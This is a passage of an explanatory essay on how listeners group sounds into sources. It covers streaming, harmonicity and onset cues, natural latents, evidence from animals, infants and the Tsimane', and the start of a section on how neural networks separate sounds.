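Researchers usually study sequential grouping with a pattern that Leon van Noorden introduced in the 1970s. It repeats a tone A, a tone B of another frequency, A again, and a silence as long as one tone, written ABA–ABA–. If listeners group all the tones into one stream, they hear a galloping rhythm. If they form two streams, they instead hear two even pulses, one of A tones and a slower one of B tones.

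Listeners are more likely to hear two streams instead of one when the sounds differ more in frequency and alternate faster. Van Noorden mapped the combinations of frequency difference and speed into three regions. In one, listeners could not hear two streams however hard they tried, and in another they could not hear one. In the ambiguous region between them, listeners could hear either by directing their attention. This is also why a solo cello can seem to play several melodies at once when the player jumps quickly between high and low notes.

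Reports of hearing a gallop are subjective, but grouping can also be tested indirectly. People judge the order of two tones much better when both belong to the same stream, so errors about order indicate that a listener has split the tones into separate streams. The same test also works for a network, which can't report a gallop unless someone trains it to.

Later experiments showed that when listeners report continuously for a minute or more, their perception doesn't settle. *Computational Models of Auditory Scene Analysis* describes it as switching between one stream and two, even with settings that strongly favour one of these. The first percept often lasts more than ten seconds and depends on the sound more than later ones do. Each listener has a characteristic pattern of switching. Because the sound stays the same throughout, its category can't depend on the sound alone. It may be better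 to describe a listener as having a probability of hearing two streams, which is near zero or one at the extreme settings and near a half in the middle. A network that always gives the same answer in the ambiguous region would differ from people even if its answer were the most common human one.

In the continuity illusion, noise replaces a short stretch of a steady tone. If the noise is loud, most listeners hear the tone continue behind it, but if the noise is quiet, they hear the tone stop and start again. According to MIT's *Bayesian Auditory Scene Analysis*, the illusion requires noise loud enough to have masked the tone if it had really continued. Listeners would still hear a continuing tone behind a quiet noise, so if they don't, it must have stopped. Behind a loud noise, the tone could have continued unheard, and one long tone is a simpler explanation than two short ones that happen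 to stop and start at the edges of the noise. The illusory continuation of background textures appears to follow from the same reasoning.

### Primitive and learned grouping

Bregman distinguished primitive grouping, which needs no knowledge of particular sounds, from learned grouping, which does. Most of the cues above are primitive. They apply to voices, violins and laboratory tones alike, and depend on measurable properties such as onset time and F0. Learned grouping, usually called schema-based, draws on knowledge of particular sounds or patterns, such as a familiar tune or the conventions of tonal music. In Bregman's framework, primitive processes produce candidate groupings in parallel, and these compete until one becomes what the listener hears.

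If any auditory categories are natural abstractions, the primitive groupings are the obvious candidates, because any listener in a world of vibrating objects could use them. A schema for a national anthem, by contrast, depends on having heard that anthem. It isn't always clear whether an experimental result reflects primitive grouping or learned schemas. People fuse the partials of speech more readily than those of a plain tone, which looks like a primitive cue supplemented by learned knowledge. Popham and colleagues raise the possibility that inharmonic speech stays as intelligible as it does partly because listeners match what they hear to stored patterns of words. They also suggest that shared changes in loudness may help.

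Thresholds also vary between people. In the 1986 mistuning experiment, one of the four listeners had no measurable threshold for the fifth and sixth partials of some tones. Among the 24 listeners tested by Azar and colleagues, thresholds for an F0 of 200 Hz averaged 4.1% with a standard deviation of 1.8. Because these groups are small and varied, matching their averages exactly is a poor test of a network. A fairer test is whether the network's thresholds fall within the human range and change in the same direction as human thresholds when the tone gets shorter or the F0 lower.

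"Primitive" also doesn't mean innate. A general rule such as "components that start together belong together" could have evolved, or a listener could learn it from a few months of ordinary sounds, since almost every sound provides an example. Adults tested in a laboratory have been shaped by both evolution and experience, so their thresholds can't show which one produced the rule.

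## Are these groupings in the sounds or in the listener?

Grouping cues, whether inherited or learned, are useful only if real sound sources follow the patterns that the cues rely on. Voices and many instruments do, for mechanical reasons, but bells, footsteps and wind do so only partly.

### Why one source makes related sounds

A voice is harmonic because the vocal folds repeat nearly the same movement, which produces only frequencies that complete a whole number of cycles in each repetition. The throat and mouth change the strength of each partial but not its frequency. A bee's wings and a finger squeaking on glass also move in regular cycles, so Cusimano and colleagues class these sounds with vowels as harmonic, although the mechanisms have little else in common. Animal calls and the sounds of many musical instruments are also harmonic, according to *Lemniscal Corticothalamic Feedback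 in Auditory Scene Analysis*.

A plucked string is harmonic for a different reason. Nothing keeps driving it, so it vibrates at its own natural frequencies. If its length is L and waves travel along it at speed c, the only waves that last are those that fit a whole number of half-wavelengths between the fixed ends:

fₙ = n·c / 2L

A string's partials fall at whole-number multiples of the lowest only if the string is thin and flexible. Real strings are slightly stiff, which raises the higher partials. On a piano string near middle C, the tenth partial is roughly 2% sharp. A metal bar has stiffness but no tension, and its first three natural frequencies are in the ratio 1 : 2.76 : 5.40. Founders tune the lowest partials of a church bell to about 1 : 2 : 2.4 : 3 : 4, where 2.4 is not a whole-number multiple of the lowest. A rule that grouped only whole-number multiples would therefore split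 the sound of a single bell.

Common onset depends much less on the kind of object, since a blow starts all its partials together whether or not they are harmonic. The partials of blown and bowed notes start less exactly together, because they build up at different speeds over tens of milliseconds. Partials are even less synchronized when they end, since the high partials of a string or bell usually die away before the low ones once the energy stops. Darwin and Sutherland's listeners also grouped a tone with the other partials more readily when it ended late than when it began early, though neural adaptation may have contributed to the difference.

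Wind and crashing waves have no repeating cycle and no partials. Cusimano and colleagues treat them, and many brief impacts, as noise. To group noises, a listener has to rely on timing and shared changes in loudness. They treat a whistle as a single partial, so it has no other partials to be in tune with.

The parts of one source don't always get louder and softer together, though. *Exploring the distribution of statistical feature parameters for natural sound textures* contrasts applause, in which loudness is highly correlated across frequencies, with running water, in which the correlation is small. Applause has the higher correlation even though it comes from hundreds of pairs of hands and the water may come from one tap. Correlated loudness is a clue that frequencies come from the same event, and only indirectly that they come from the same object. One clap excites many frequencies at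 once, while one bubble rings mostly at a single frequency that depends on its size.

### What a coincidence is worth

A cue is also useful only if unrelated sources rarely produce it by chance. Cusimano and colleagues describe a listener who hears several frequency components at once, which could come from one harmonic source or from several whistles that happen to coincide. A rough calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than published results, can give an idea of how rare such a coincidence is.

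Suppose there are five components, and that each counts as in tune if it lies within 3% of F0 of some harmonic. With F0 at 200 Hz, that means within 6 Hz of 200, 400, 600 and so on. The accepted zones cover 6% of the frequency axis, so a whistle at a random frequency falls into one with probability 0.06. All five do so with probability

0.06⁵ ≈ 0.0000008

or about 8 in 10 million. The listener doesn't know F0 in advance, though, and trying many values gives chance more opportunities. With 100 values, enough to cover 80 to 400 Hz in steps of about 1.6%, the probability that at least one fits is at most 100 times larger, or about 8 in 100,000. Steps ten times finer would still leave it below 1 in 1,000.

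The same reasoning applies to onsets. If five components start at random moments within one second and one is chosen as the reference, each of the other four has a probability of about 0.06 of starting within 30 milliseconds before or after it. The probability that all four do is 0.06⁴, or about 1.3 in 100,000.

Bayes' rule turns these coincidences into evidence:

odds after listening = odds before × P(match | one source) / P(match | separate sources)

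Suppose that separate sources are initially 1,000 times more likely than a single source, and that a single source almost always produces a match. Harmonicity alone multiplies the odds of a single source by about 13,000, bringing them to 13 to 1. Synchronous onsets alone bring them to 77 to 1. If the two coincidences are independent, together they bring the odds to about a million to one.

Those odds are too high, because each assumption makes the cues look more reliable than they are. Single sources don't always produce matching components, and if only a tenth of them were harmonic, the factor of 13,000 would drop to 1,300. The frequencies and starting times of real sources aren't random either. Musicians tune to one another and play on the beat, and when two notes are exactly an octave apart, every partial of the upper note coincides with a partial of the lower one.

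Five unrelated whistles are also an unusually easy alternative explanation to rule out. In conversation, the alternative is normally a second voice with its own harmonic series. Once listeners have the first voice's F0, they still have to decide whether a further partial belongs to that voice, and a match favours it by only 1/0.06, or about 17 to 1.

A mismatch can be stronger evidence than a match. If one in a hundred of a voice's partials falls outside the accepted zone, a partial found there favours a separate source by 0.94/0.01, or 94 to 1. On these numbers, a partial that is in tune but starts early, or starts on time but is out of tune, is still more likely to be separate, by 94/17, or between 5 and 6 to 1. People hear both cases as separate, at least when the discrepancy is large enough. The "one in a hundred" is a guess, but the asymmetry holds whenever partials from the same source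 match more reliably than partials from different sources mismatch.

Human tolerance also differs from the one assumed here. People allow a partial to stray by roughly a fixed percentage of its own frequency. For the tenth partial, 2% of its own frequency is 20% of F0 in each direction, so a random whistle would fall within the tolerance about 40% of the time, and a match would be weak evidence of a common source. However, this kind of tolerance would still group the piano string's partials as one sound.

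### Measuring the cues in recordings

Mechanics explains why the cues could work, but not how well they work in the sounds people hear. *Early recognition of speech* objects that research on grouping has relied on arbitrary patterns from oscillators and noise generators and largely avoided scenes produced by real mechanical sources. If researchers choose cues by intuition and then build stimuli around them, they will find those cues and may miss others.

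Młynarski and McDermott (2019), in *Ecological origins of perceptual grouping principles in the auditory system*, started instead from recordings of speech and musical instruments. They had outlined the method in *Natural Sound Statistics Predict Auditory Grouping Principles* (2018). A learning procedure rebuilt the cochleagram of each recording by adding small patches of sound from a learned stock of 80, placed wherever they were needed in time. It could add patches but not subtract them, and it had to use few at a time. These patches, or features, are the local pieces that a listener would have to group.

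Młynarski and McDermott next examined which features occur together. For each feature, they picked out the moments when its activity was in the top 5% of its range. They then measured the average activity of every other feature at various time offsets from those moments. They counted a pair as co-occurring if the other feature was more active than usual, and as not co-occurring if it was less active.

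A small model summarizes the co-occurrence data, which contain too many numbers to read directly. It scores each feature against a few templates learned from the data and predicts that two features will co-occur if their scores are similar. Four templates were enough to classify pairs with 81% accuracy.

One template tracks change over time, so features that start or end together receive similar scores. It also detects sets of harmonics that don't line up with each other. Common onset and harmonicity therefore emerged without anyone specifying them. Another template measures roughly where a feature's energy lies in frequency. Psychologists already knew that distance in frequency separates successive tones, but this result suggested that it should also matter for simultaneous sounds. The remaining two templates compare patterns of modulation, meaning how energy varies across time and frequency.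 They give tones and clicks different scores, for example. Młynarski and McDermott knew of no earlier work on auditory scene analysis that described this cue.

To test whether people use these regularities, the researchers superimposed features to make new sounds. On each trial, listeners heard one pair from the 10% most likely to co-occur and one from the 10% least likely, and judged which contained two sources. They reliably chose the unlikely pair. They did only slightly worse than on a comparison task with real speech, where one sound was a single talker and the other a mixture of talkers. When the researchers instead chose pairs using the co-occurrence statistics of modulated noise, listeners could not do the task. So co-occurrence statistics predicted listeners' judgments only when they came from sounds like those people hear.

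The 2019 paper also reports that listeners rely on each cue in proportion to how informative it is about co-occurrence in natural sounds. This is stronger evidence than a matching list of cues would be, because the recordings predict how much listeners rely on each cue as well as which cues they use. Such weighting would also fit people's near-insensitivity to coherent frequency movement, if that cue is as redundant in natural sounds as it seems.

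This evidence has two limitations. The "natural" sounds were speech and instruments, both made by people, and statistics from engines, rain and insects might favour other cues or weight the same cues differently. The recordings were also largely sorted by source. If most of them contain one talker or one instrument, features that occur together will nearly always share a source, which isn't guaranteed in everyday listening. McDermott, Wrobleski and Oxenham (2011) call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because listeners need assumptions about sources to separate a mixture, but they rarely hear isolated sources in natural environments from which to learn those assumptions.

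Mixing is probably a less severe problem than it sounds. Unrelated sources overlap only by chance, so their features don't systematically occur together. Mixing weakens the pattern within each source without erasing it, and a learner with enough mixtures could still find it. *A Gestalt inference model for auditory scene segregation* (Chakrabarty and Elhilali, 2019) reports that a network trained on soundscapes of speech, music and nature learned cues resembling the classic ones.

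### F0 and onset as natural latents

If features of one source go together because the source has an F0 and a starting time, those two numbers look like the compact summaries that the natural abstractions hypothesis predicts. Wentworth's formal version of the idea makes it possible to check. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

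P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)  (mediation)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)  (redundancy)

Mediation means that anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part from the other. Redundancy means that Λ can be worked out from either part alone. Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk, and anyone who knows that reading learns almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

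The parts have to be large enough. One roll of a loaded die gives little evidence of how it is loaded, so Wentworth and Lorell split 1,000 rolls into two halves of 500, each of which gives a lot. They also allow approximation, measuring errors in bits of remaining uncertainty.

Their central theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Anything that can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is information they share, and a mediator must contain all the information they share. If mediation holds with error ε_med and redundancy with error ε_red, the mediator leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so knowing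 the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

This means that if two learners make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and the first has a natural latent, the second must have that latent's information too, whatever else it uses, as long as its own latents explain how the parts interact. Only natural latents come with this guarantee, because the second learner could always use X₁ or X₂ itself as its explanation.

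Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss sound, so this example applies their definition but isn't their result. For a voice with an F0 of 120 Hz, let X₁ be the frequencies of partials 1 to 5 (120 to 600 Hz) and X₂ those of partials 6 to 10 (720 to 1,200 Hz).

These parts carry redundant information about the F0. Each has five neighbouring partials spaced 120 Hz apart, and that spacing reveals the F0 even in the upper group, which contains nothing at 120 Hz. A single partial would not be enough, since 720 Hz could belong to an F0 of 720, 360, 240, 180, 144 or 120 Hz. Five partials can also mislead if they are not neighbours. The even-numbered ones, at 240, 480, 720, 960 and 1,200 Hz, match the first five harmonics of a voice at 240 Hz, so a run of neighbours is the safe choice.

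F0 also satisfies the mediation condition. Suppose F0 is equally likely to take any of 100 values. While F0 is unknown, the lower group carries log₂100, or about 6.6, bits of information about the upper group. Once F0 is known, it determines the upper frequencies, and the lower group adds almost no further information about them. If the pitch glides, the latent is the whole course of F0 over time.

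Onset time is an even better example because one partial is usually enough to recover it. Once we know when the source started, the small remaining differences between partials depend mostly on how each one builds up. *Temporal coherence effects on voice attribution in multi-speaker stream segregation* cites thresholds of 2 to 4 milliseconds for noticing that two isolated tones start at different times, but musical sounds still fuse across gaps of tens of milliseconds. Listeners presumably tolerate these larger gaps because the partials of a real source rarely start exactly together.

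So any learner that explains why the low and high partials of voices go together must have information that fixes F0, whatever its ears or goals. This conclusion is strong, but it concerns only available information, the weakest grade of convergence. A network that simply stored the lower five partials would satisfy the theorem without computing F0. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument, not a proof, that a learner would actually use such a variable. A system with limited capacity should prefer the smallest variable that suffices, and one that must cope with missing inputs should prefer a variable it can recover from whichever inputs remain. Both pressures seem real for a person in a noisy room but may be weaker for a large network trained on clean recordings.

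### Where the definition stops fitting

F0 and onset are natural latents over the frequencies and starting times of partials, but a voice's loudness is harder to summarize. When a speaker shouts, most partials get stronger together, so the two groups remain related even after F0 and onset are known. Adding overall loudness to the latent removes some of this relation. Tongue and lip movements strengthen some partials and weaken others, so the latent must also include the shape of the vocal tract. Each addition improves mediation but reduces redundancy, because the whole shape can't be inferred from a few partials in one frequency range. There may be no compact variable that meets both conditions well for the complete sound.

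Rooms add a second cause that the partials share. Walls return delayed copies of every sound, which blur its ending and, when a voice's pitch glides, mix traces of its earlier F0 with the current one. Two voices in the same room also share features that come from its echoes rather than from either talker. Traer and McDermott (2017), in *Statistics of natural reverberation enable perceptual separation of sound and space*, point out that people can still identify both the source and the surroundings. According to *Listening in complex acoustic scenes*, people separate the two less well when reverberation differs markedly from values measured in inner-city and rural places. Here the listener contributes knowledge of how rooms usually behave, although that knowledge also comes from the world.

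The argument has a deeper gap when voices overlap. To recover F0 from five partials, a listener must already know that they belong together, which is what grouping is supposed to establish. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners have agreed on how to divide the system into parts. Frequency bands provide a division that doesn't depend on knowing the grouping. For two voices, the latent is then a pair of F0s, which is still recoverable if each band contains enough partials from both. But if one voice is muffled and has no partials in the upper band, redundancy fails for that voice even though its F0 is definite.

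The definition also leaves open what counts as one source. In a choir of thirty, each singer has an F0 and a slightly different onset, so the choir could count as thirty sources. But the singers also share a chord and a beat, which are natural latents at a larger scale and can be recovered from almost any section of the choir. Similarly, a car produces engine noise, tyre hiss and perhaps the whine of a fan. These sounds aren't harmonically related, but they arrive and leave together, and they all change when the driver accelerates. Whether it is more useful to hear one car or three noises depends on what the listener is doing, such as crossing the road or looking for a fault.

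Cusimano and colleagues ran into this problem with their model, which allows each source to make only one type of sound. McDermott Lab's *Oversegmentation deviations in simultaneous sounds with common cause (Supplementary Figure 7)* collects examples in which the model divides what people hear as a single source. It splits a telephone's sound into the ringing and the striker, and a flute note into a tone and breath noise. Both divisions are physically reasonable, since the parts come from different processes. People group them anyway, perhaps because the processes always occur together. Deroche and Gracco (2019), in *Segregation of voices with single or double fundamental frequencies*, deliberately created a similar conflict with speech that has two steady F0s, so that its harmonicity indicates two voices even though the movements of a single mouth indicate one.

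The relations are thus in the sounds. Partials of a voice share an F0 whether or not anyone is listening, and a learner that ignored this would need a less efficient way to predict them. The listener has to set how much mistuning to tolerate, how to weigh one cue against another, and at what scale to stop dividing. Młynarski and McDermott's results suggest that the weighting of cues also reflects regularities in the world, or at least in the part of it that a listener has heard. The scale is the least constrained of the three, because the sound of a flute can be grouped as one source or as two, the tone and the breath. Learners with similar experience should therefore agree more about which partials belong to a voice than about whether the breath belongs to the flute.

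## Do animals, infants and people of other cultures group sound in the same way?

The human measurements come mostly from Western adults, whose grouping could reflect human anatomy, a lifetime of speech or the harmonies of Western music as much as the structure of sound. Animals, newborns and people who have heard little Western music differ from these adults in some of these respects, so comparing the groups can test convergence without a neural network. The clearest similarity is that they all use the difference in frequency between successive sounds, a simple cue. There is less evidence about harmonicity and onset, at least in other species.

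### Separating sounds by frequency

Many animals can pick out a call that matters to them from a noisy background, but it is hard to tell how they do it. On a 2008 McGill University web page, *Is ASA innate?*, Bregman describes starlings that learned to peck only when a mixture of two birdsongs included a starling's. They were right 85% of the time and could immediately do the same with new recordings. Bregman points out that they may have recognised some feature of starling song that survives mixing, without hearing two separate singers.

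Scott MacDougall-Shackleton and colleagues got around this problem in 1998 with the ABA–ABA– pattern used on people. Using tones of a single frequency, they trained starlings to peck one key for a galloping rhythm and another for an even one. They then played the pattern with two different frequencies. The birds should choose the gallop key if they heard one stream and the even key if they heard two. They chose the even key more often as the frequency difference grew from 50 Hz to more than 3,500 Hz, just as people more often report hearing two streams.

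Goldfish seem to separate sounds by frequency too. Richard Fay conditioned them to respond to a mixture of fast pulses at 625 Hz and slow pulses at 238 Hz, then tested them with one frequency at a time. They responded to fast pulses at the high frequency and slow pulses at the low one, but not to the opposite pairings. If they had heard the mixture as one sound, they would have had no reason to connect each rate with its frequency.

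The cue helps frogs with a task they face in the wild. Female gray treefrogs approach calls that pulse about 45 times a second, in ponds where several other species are calling. Nityananda and Bee (2011), in *Finding Your Mate at a Cocktail Party*, played 40 females an artificial call at this rate and filled the gaps between its pulses with pulses from a second, continuous sound. A frog that merged the two would hear 91 pulses a second, a rate that females find unattractive.

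When the two sounds were 3 semitones apart, the frogs responded no better than when the frequencies were identical. At separations of 6 semitones (a frequency ratio of about 1.41) or more, they responded significantly more readily, and the benefit levelled off at 12 semitones. The frogs could hear the distracting sounds that caused no trouble, because a frequency that didn't disrupt a call at 1.3 kHz could disrupt one at 2.6 kHz, and vice versa. The calls of American toads lie about 6 semitones from the main components of the treefrog's call, so the difference in frequency could help a female ignore toads. It would help her much less to tell apart rival males of her own species, whose calls usually lie within 3 semitones of one another.

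People also tend to hear two streams when tones differ by 6 semitones or more, but the two results match only roughly. The human threshold changes with the speed of the tones, and Nityananda and Bee tested frequency differences only in 3-semitone steps. They also couldn't rule out forward masking, in which each distracting pulse briefly makes the ear less sensitive to the next pulse of the call. Masking weakens as frequencies move apart, so it would produce a similar pattern of responses even if the frogs never heard two sources.

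The insect evidence comes from katydids, relatives of crickets. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, a single auditory neuron called TN-1 responds to slow pulses but not to fast ones. When both play at once at different frequencies, it keeps responding to the slow pulses. The summary attributes this to mechanisms within TN-1. One simple possibility is that the fast pulses exhaust only the neuron's inputs at their own frequency, leaving its other inputs able to respond. That would keep the two sounds apart without representing either as a source.

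### Harmonicity and onset in other animals

Ferrets are very good at detecting a mistuned partial. Homma, Happel and colleagues (2017), in *A Role for Auditory Corticothalamic Feedback in the Perception of Complex Sounds*, trained eight of them to leave a water spout when the fourth partial of a repeating tone went out of tune. The tone's F0 was 400 Hz, so this partial belonged at 1,600 Hz. Two of the ferrets each had a threshold of 7.8 Hz (about 0.5% of the partial's frequency), and another had a threshold of 0.9 Hz (about 0.06%). Both thresholds are below the 0.94% that practised people needed to notice any change in the fourth partial of a 200 Hz tone.

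This precision is a reason to doubt that the ferrets heard two sounds. When Homma and colleagues moved the partial to 1,792 Hz, a neuron in the thalamus, a relay station below the cortex, began to fire with a rhythm of 208 Hz, the difference between 1,792 Hz and the next partial at 2,000 Hz. Mistuning therefore changes the timing of nerve responses, and a ferret could learn to detect that change, much as people can notice roughness without hearing a second tone.

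Homma and colleagues destroyed about 60% of the neurons that carry feedback from one layer of the ferrets' primary auditory cortex to the thalamus, which researchers can't do in healthy people. Thresholds for detecting mistuning rose from 7.8 to 17.8 Hz in one animal, from 7.8 to 13.5 Hz in another (not a statistically significant change) and from 0.9 to 2.9 Hz in the third. The animals could still do the task when the tones also differed in loudness, so the damage hadn't just made them forget it. This is close to a test of internal use, but it shows only that the feedback helps ferrets detect mistuning and doesn't establish that it assigns partials to sources.

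Separating two voices by their F0s is a different task, which animal experiments have largely not tested. Ward, Tarka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pitch at the Cocktail Party* that streaming studies in animals have used pure tones. The ear sorts sound by frequency, so it already separates two tones that are far apart in frequency. Two voices have partials throughout the same range, so a listener has to work out which partials share an F0. It is still largely unknown whether starlings or ferrets do this when they listen to a mixture.

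There is good evidence that animals extract F0 from single sounds, though not always as people do. People rely mainly on the low partials, which their sharply tuned cochleas separate. Ferrets and chinchillas have broader tuning. According to *The role of cochlear place coding in the perception of frequency modulation*, they seem to rely mainly on the regular pulsing that high partials produce when several fall within the same cochlear filter. *Across-species differences in pitch perception are consistent with differences in cochlear filtering* describes how experimenters can separate these two cues in ferrets by playing tones with only low or only high partials, or by randomising the starting phases of the partials, which flattens the pulsing but leaves the frequencies unchanged.

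This difference is more encouraging for the natural abstractions hypothesis than it looks, because F0 can be recovered from several parts of a sound and each species seems to use the part that its ear represents best. Different learners could therefore compute the same summary of the world in different ways. But even if they agreed about F0 in ordinary voices, they would disagree about some artificial sounds, such as tones with randomised phases.

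Onset synchrony is a plausible cue for almost any animal. *The Temporal Scaffolding of Sensory Organization*, a 2025 review, argues that all animals live among objects whose parts occur close together in time. In an experiment that Ward and colleagues describe, Geissler and Ehret shifted the onsets of individual harmonics in a mouse pup's call, and nursing mothers responded less often to the altered calls. Perhaps the harmonics no longer fused, but the mothers may also have failed to recognise an odd-sounding call. The evidence from macaques is cleaner. *The Contribution of Primary Auditory Cortex to Auditory Categorization in Behaving Monkeys* reports that macaques, like people, respond differently when two tones sound together than when they alternate. The longer the macaques listen, the more likely they are to report a large difference between the tones, much as people become more likely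 to hear two streams.

### Newborns

Newborns can't press keys or describe what they hear, so István Winkler and colleagues recorded brain activity from sleeping babies aged two to five days. The McGill University page describes three conditions. In one, a tone repeated at the same loudness except for an occasional louder one, and the babies' brains responded to the change. In another, loudness and frequency varied all the time, so a louder tone was not unusual, and the babies' brains did not respond to it in this way.

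The critical condition interleaved the steady sequence with lower tones of varying loudness. Loudness now varied constantly across the combined sequence, so the occasional louder high tone should have stood out only if the babies' brains separated the high tones from the low ones. The response to the louder tone returned, so the sleeping babies had separated the two sequences.

Bregman takes this as support for the view that some grouping is present at birth. Innate grouping would help with the chicken-and-egg problem of learning about sources from mixtures, because a baby who already hears separate events can start to learn what a voice or a creaking cradle sounds like. The result doesn't entirely rule out learning, since babies hear muffled sounds for weeks before birth. It also applies only to the separation of successive sounds by frequency.

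It is harder to show that grouping by harmonicity is inherited. In adults, a mistuned partial produces a distinctive brain response even when the listener is watching a silent film, so the process doesn't need attention, though it could still be learned. Bregman notes that exposure to voices could teach a young brain that harmonics occur together, and a baby of a few months has heard many voices. Later experience also affects how well animals separate sounds. According to *Listening in complex acoustic scenes*, rats raised in patterned noise become better at distinguishing vocalisations from noise.

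Whether grouping is inherited or learned also affects how much evidence of convergence each listener provides. If every baby learned from experience that harmonics belong together, each would be a separate example of a learner reaching the same rule, though with much the same ear and brain. If babies inherit the rule, they share it because it evolved once, so testing more of them adds little evidence.

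### The Tsimane'

Western listeners hear certain pairs of notes as blending into one, and find many of the same pairs pleasant. The F0s of two notes are in the ratio 2:1 for an octave, 3:2 for a fifth and 4:3 for a fourth. If one note is at 200 Hz and the other is a fifth above at 300 Hz, all their partials are multiples of 100 Hz, so together they resemble a single harmonic sound with some partials missing. Notes at 200 and 225 Hz, a major second apart, fit only a harmonic series based on 25 Hz, with most of its partials missing. But Western music is full of octaves and fifths, so listeners might have learned to hear them as units.

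*Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* (McPherson, Dolan and colleagues, 2020) compared 28 non-musicians in Boston with 31 Tsimane' people from Bolivian villages without electricity. The Tsimane' have traditionally not performed music in groups, so they have little experience of simultaneous notes. On each trial, people heard two notes and judged whether there were one or two sounds. The eight intervals alternated between consonant and dissonant as they got wider, so a tendency to fuse notes that were close in pitch would not favour the consonant ones.

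Both groups fused the consonant intervals more often than the dissonant ones, whether the notes were synthetic or sung. The octave fused most, and with synthetic notes the fifth and fourth each fused more than the dissonant intervals nearest them in size. In another test, both groups were better at telling one sung vowel from two when the vowels were harmonic rather than inharmonic. But the Tsimane' more often mistook two notes for one, and in earlier research they had been less sensitive than Westerners to mistuned partials.

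The same people also rated how pleasant the intervals were. Bostonians strongly preferred the consonant ones, while the Tsimane' showed no detectable preference, as in an earlier study. The Tsimane' did prefer laughs to gasps and smooth tones to rough ones, so they evidently understood the task. Fusion does not explain Western preferences very well either. Among 100 Westerners tested online, intervals that fused more were generally rated as more pleasant (a correlation of 0.85), but people whose fusion depended more on consonance did not prefer consonance more strongly (a correlation of 0.01).

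Listeners here therefore share grouping but differ in much of their evaluation of the sounds. They may share some evaluation too, since *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* links its finding of an automatic aversion to the rough major second with a similar dislike among the Tsimane'. The difference between grouping and evaluation is a small example of how learners could share concepts without sharing values, a possibility that matters to alignment researchers interested in natural abstractions.

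Cultures also differ in whether people hear notes an octave apart as equivalent, a category closely related to fusion. Americans who sing back a melody outside their range tend to move it by a whole number of octaves, as if notes an octave apart were versions of the same note. The Tsimane' don't, although they fuse notes an octave apart when they sound together. The physical relation is the same in both cases, but hearing successive notes as equivalent seems to depend on musical experience in a way that fusing simultaneous notes does not.

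McPherson and colleagues conclude that the fusion probably comes from general mechanisms for separating harmonic sounds rather than from experience with musical harmony. That is reasonable, but the comparison removes most of the influence of Western music without removing that of the human ear or of speech. The Tsimane' have heard voices all their lives, and voices are harmonic in every culture.

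### How much shared ancestry explains

*Neuronal Correlates of Auditory Streaming in Monkey Auditory Cortex for Tone Sequences* lists experiments on streaming in several mammals and other vertebrates, and infers that the species share neural mechanisms. Nityananda and Bee suggest that the ability to separate sounds by frequency may have arisen in fish and been passed down to other vertebrates, including frogs and people. If they are right, these species inherited the ability rather than evolving it independently, so the list is much weaker evidence of convergence than it appears.

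A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker the evidence is when species inherit an ability from a shared ancestor. Suppose a hearing system had a 1 in 4 chance of separating sounds by frequency even if nothing in its environment favoured doing so. The probability that five species that had evolved hearing independently would all do so is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. If all five inherited the ability from one ancestor and never lost it, the probability would be 1 in 4, the same as for a single species. Adding an insect, whose ears evolved separately, would reduce it to 1 in 16, while adding more vertebrates would not change it.

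Animals can lose inherited abilities that stop being useful, so the fact that fish, frogs, birds and mammals all separate sounds by frequency suggests that the ability has remained useful in very different surroundings. Evidence from frogs deserves more weight than evidence from another primate would, because frogs lack an auditory cortex and their inner ears use two separate organs for different ranges of airborne sound. According to *Stream Segregation in the Perception of Sinusoidally Amplitude-Modulated Tones*, starlings' hearing resolves time and frequency about as finely as ours, so evidence from them deserves less weight than their evolutionary distance from us implies.

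The katydid is the best independent case, but it is only one case, and another summary on Grantome describes it as the only invertebrate system in which researchers had found streaming. The finding also concerns only frequency separation, so it is not evidence that insects group partials by harmonicity, the cue for which a shared category would be most interesting.

The animal evidence therefore suggests only that any learner will probably keep widely separated frequencies apart if it receives sound already divided into frequency bands and has to respond to whatever made the sound. This evidence can't show whether a learner without such an ear, or without any need to find mates and avoid predators, would do the same. The human evidence on harmonicity is better, but it comes from one species. Neural networks share no ancestor with us, although many receive sound through an imitation of the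 human cochlea.

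## Do networks trained to separate sounds use the same cues?

The separation networks that researchers have examined rely on harmonicity, as people do, but far more heavily. Shifting the partials by amounts that listeners barely notice can stop a network from separating two voices at all. Networks trained on a wider range of sounds also respond to onset and to distance in frequency, though they weigh these cues differently from people. On the classic auditory illusions, six published networks all matched listeners less well than a hand-built model.

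### How a separation network works

Conv-TasNet, one of the most studied designs, has an encoder, a separator and a decoder. The encoder measures how strongly each short slice of the waveform, about 2 milliseconds long in some versions, matches each of a set of learned filters. This gives a grid of numbers similar to a cochleagram, except that its channels are learned in training rather than set by anatomy. The separator, which contains most of the network's stages, takes a long stretch of this grid as input and produces a mask for each source, which is a second grid made of weights. Multiplying the encoder's grid by a mask keeps the parts that belong to one source, and the decoder turns the result back into a waveform.

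Suppose one filter outputs 10 for some slice, with 8 from the first voice and 2 from the second. The right weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. The separator cannot determine these weights from the 10 alone, so it has to infer them from other filters and other moments, and grouping cues can help.

Training rewards outputs that resemble the original recordings. A common score is

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀( ‖αs‖² / ‖αs − ŝ‖² )

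where s is the true voice, ŝ is the network's output, and α rescales the true voice so that overall loudness doesn't matter. The result is in decibels, and researchers usually report how much it improves on the unseparated mixture. For two equally loud voices, an improvement of 10 dB means that the remaining error has a tenth of the voice's power, and 20 dB means a hundredth. After an improvement of 0.7 dB the error still has about 85% of the voice's power, so the output is hardly better than the mixture.

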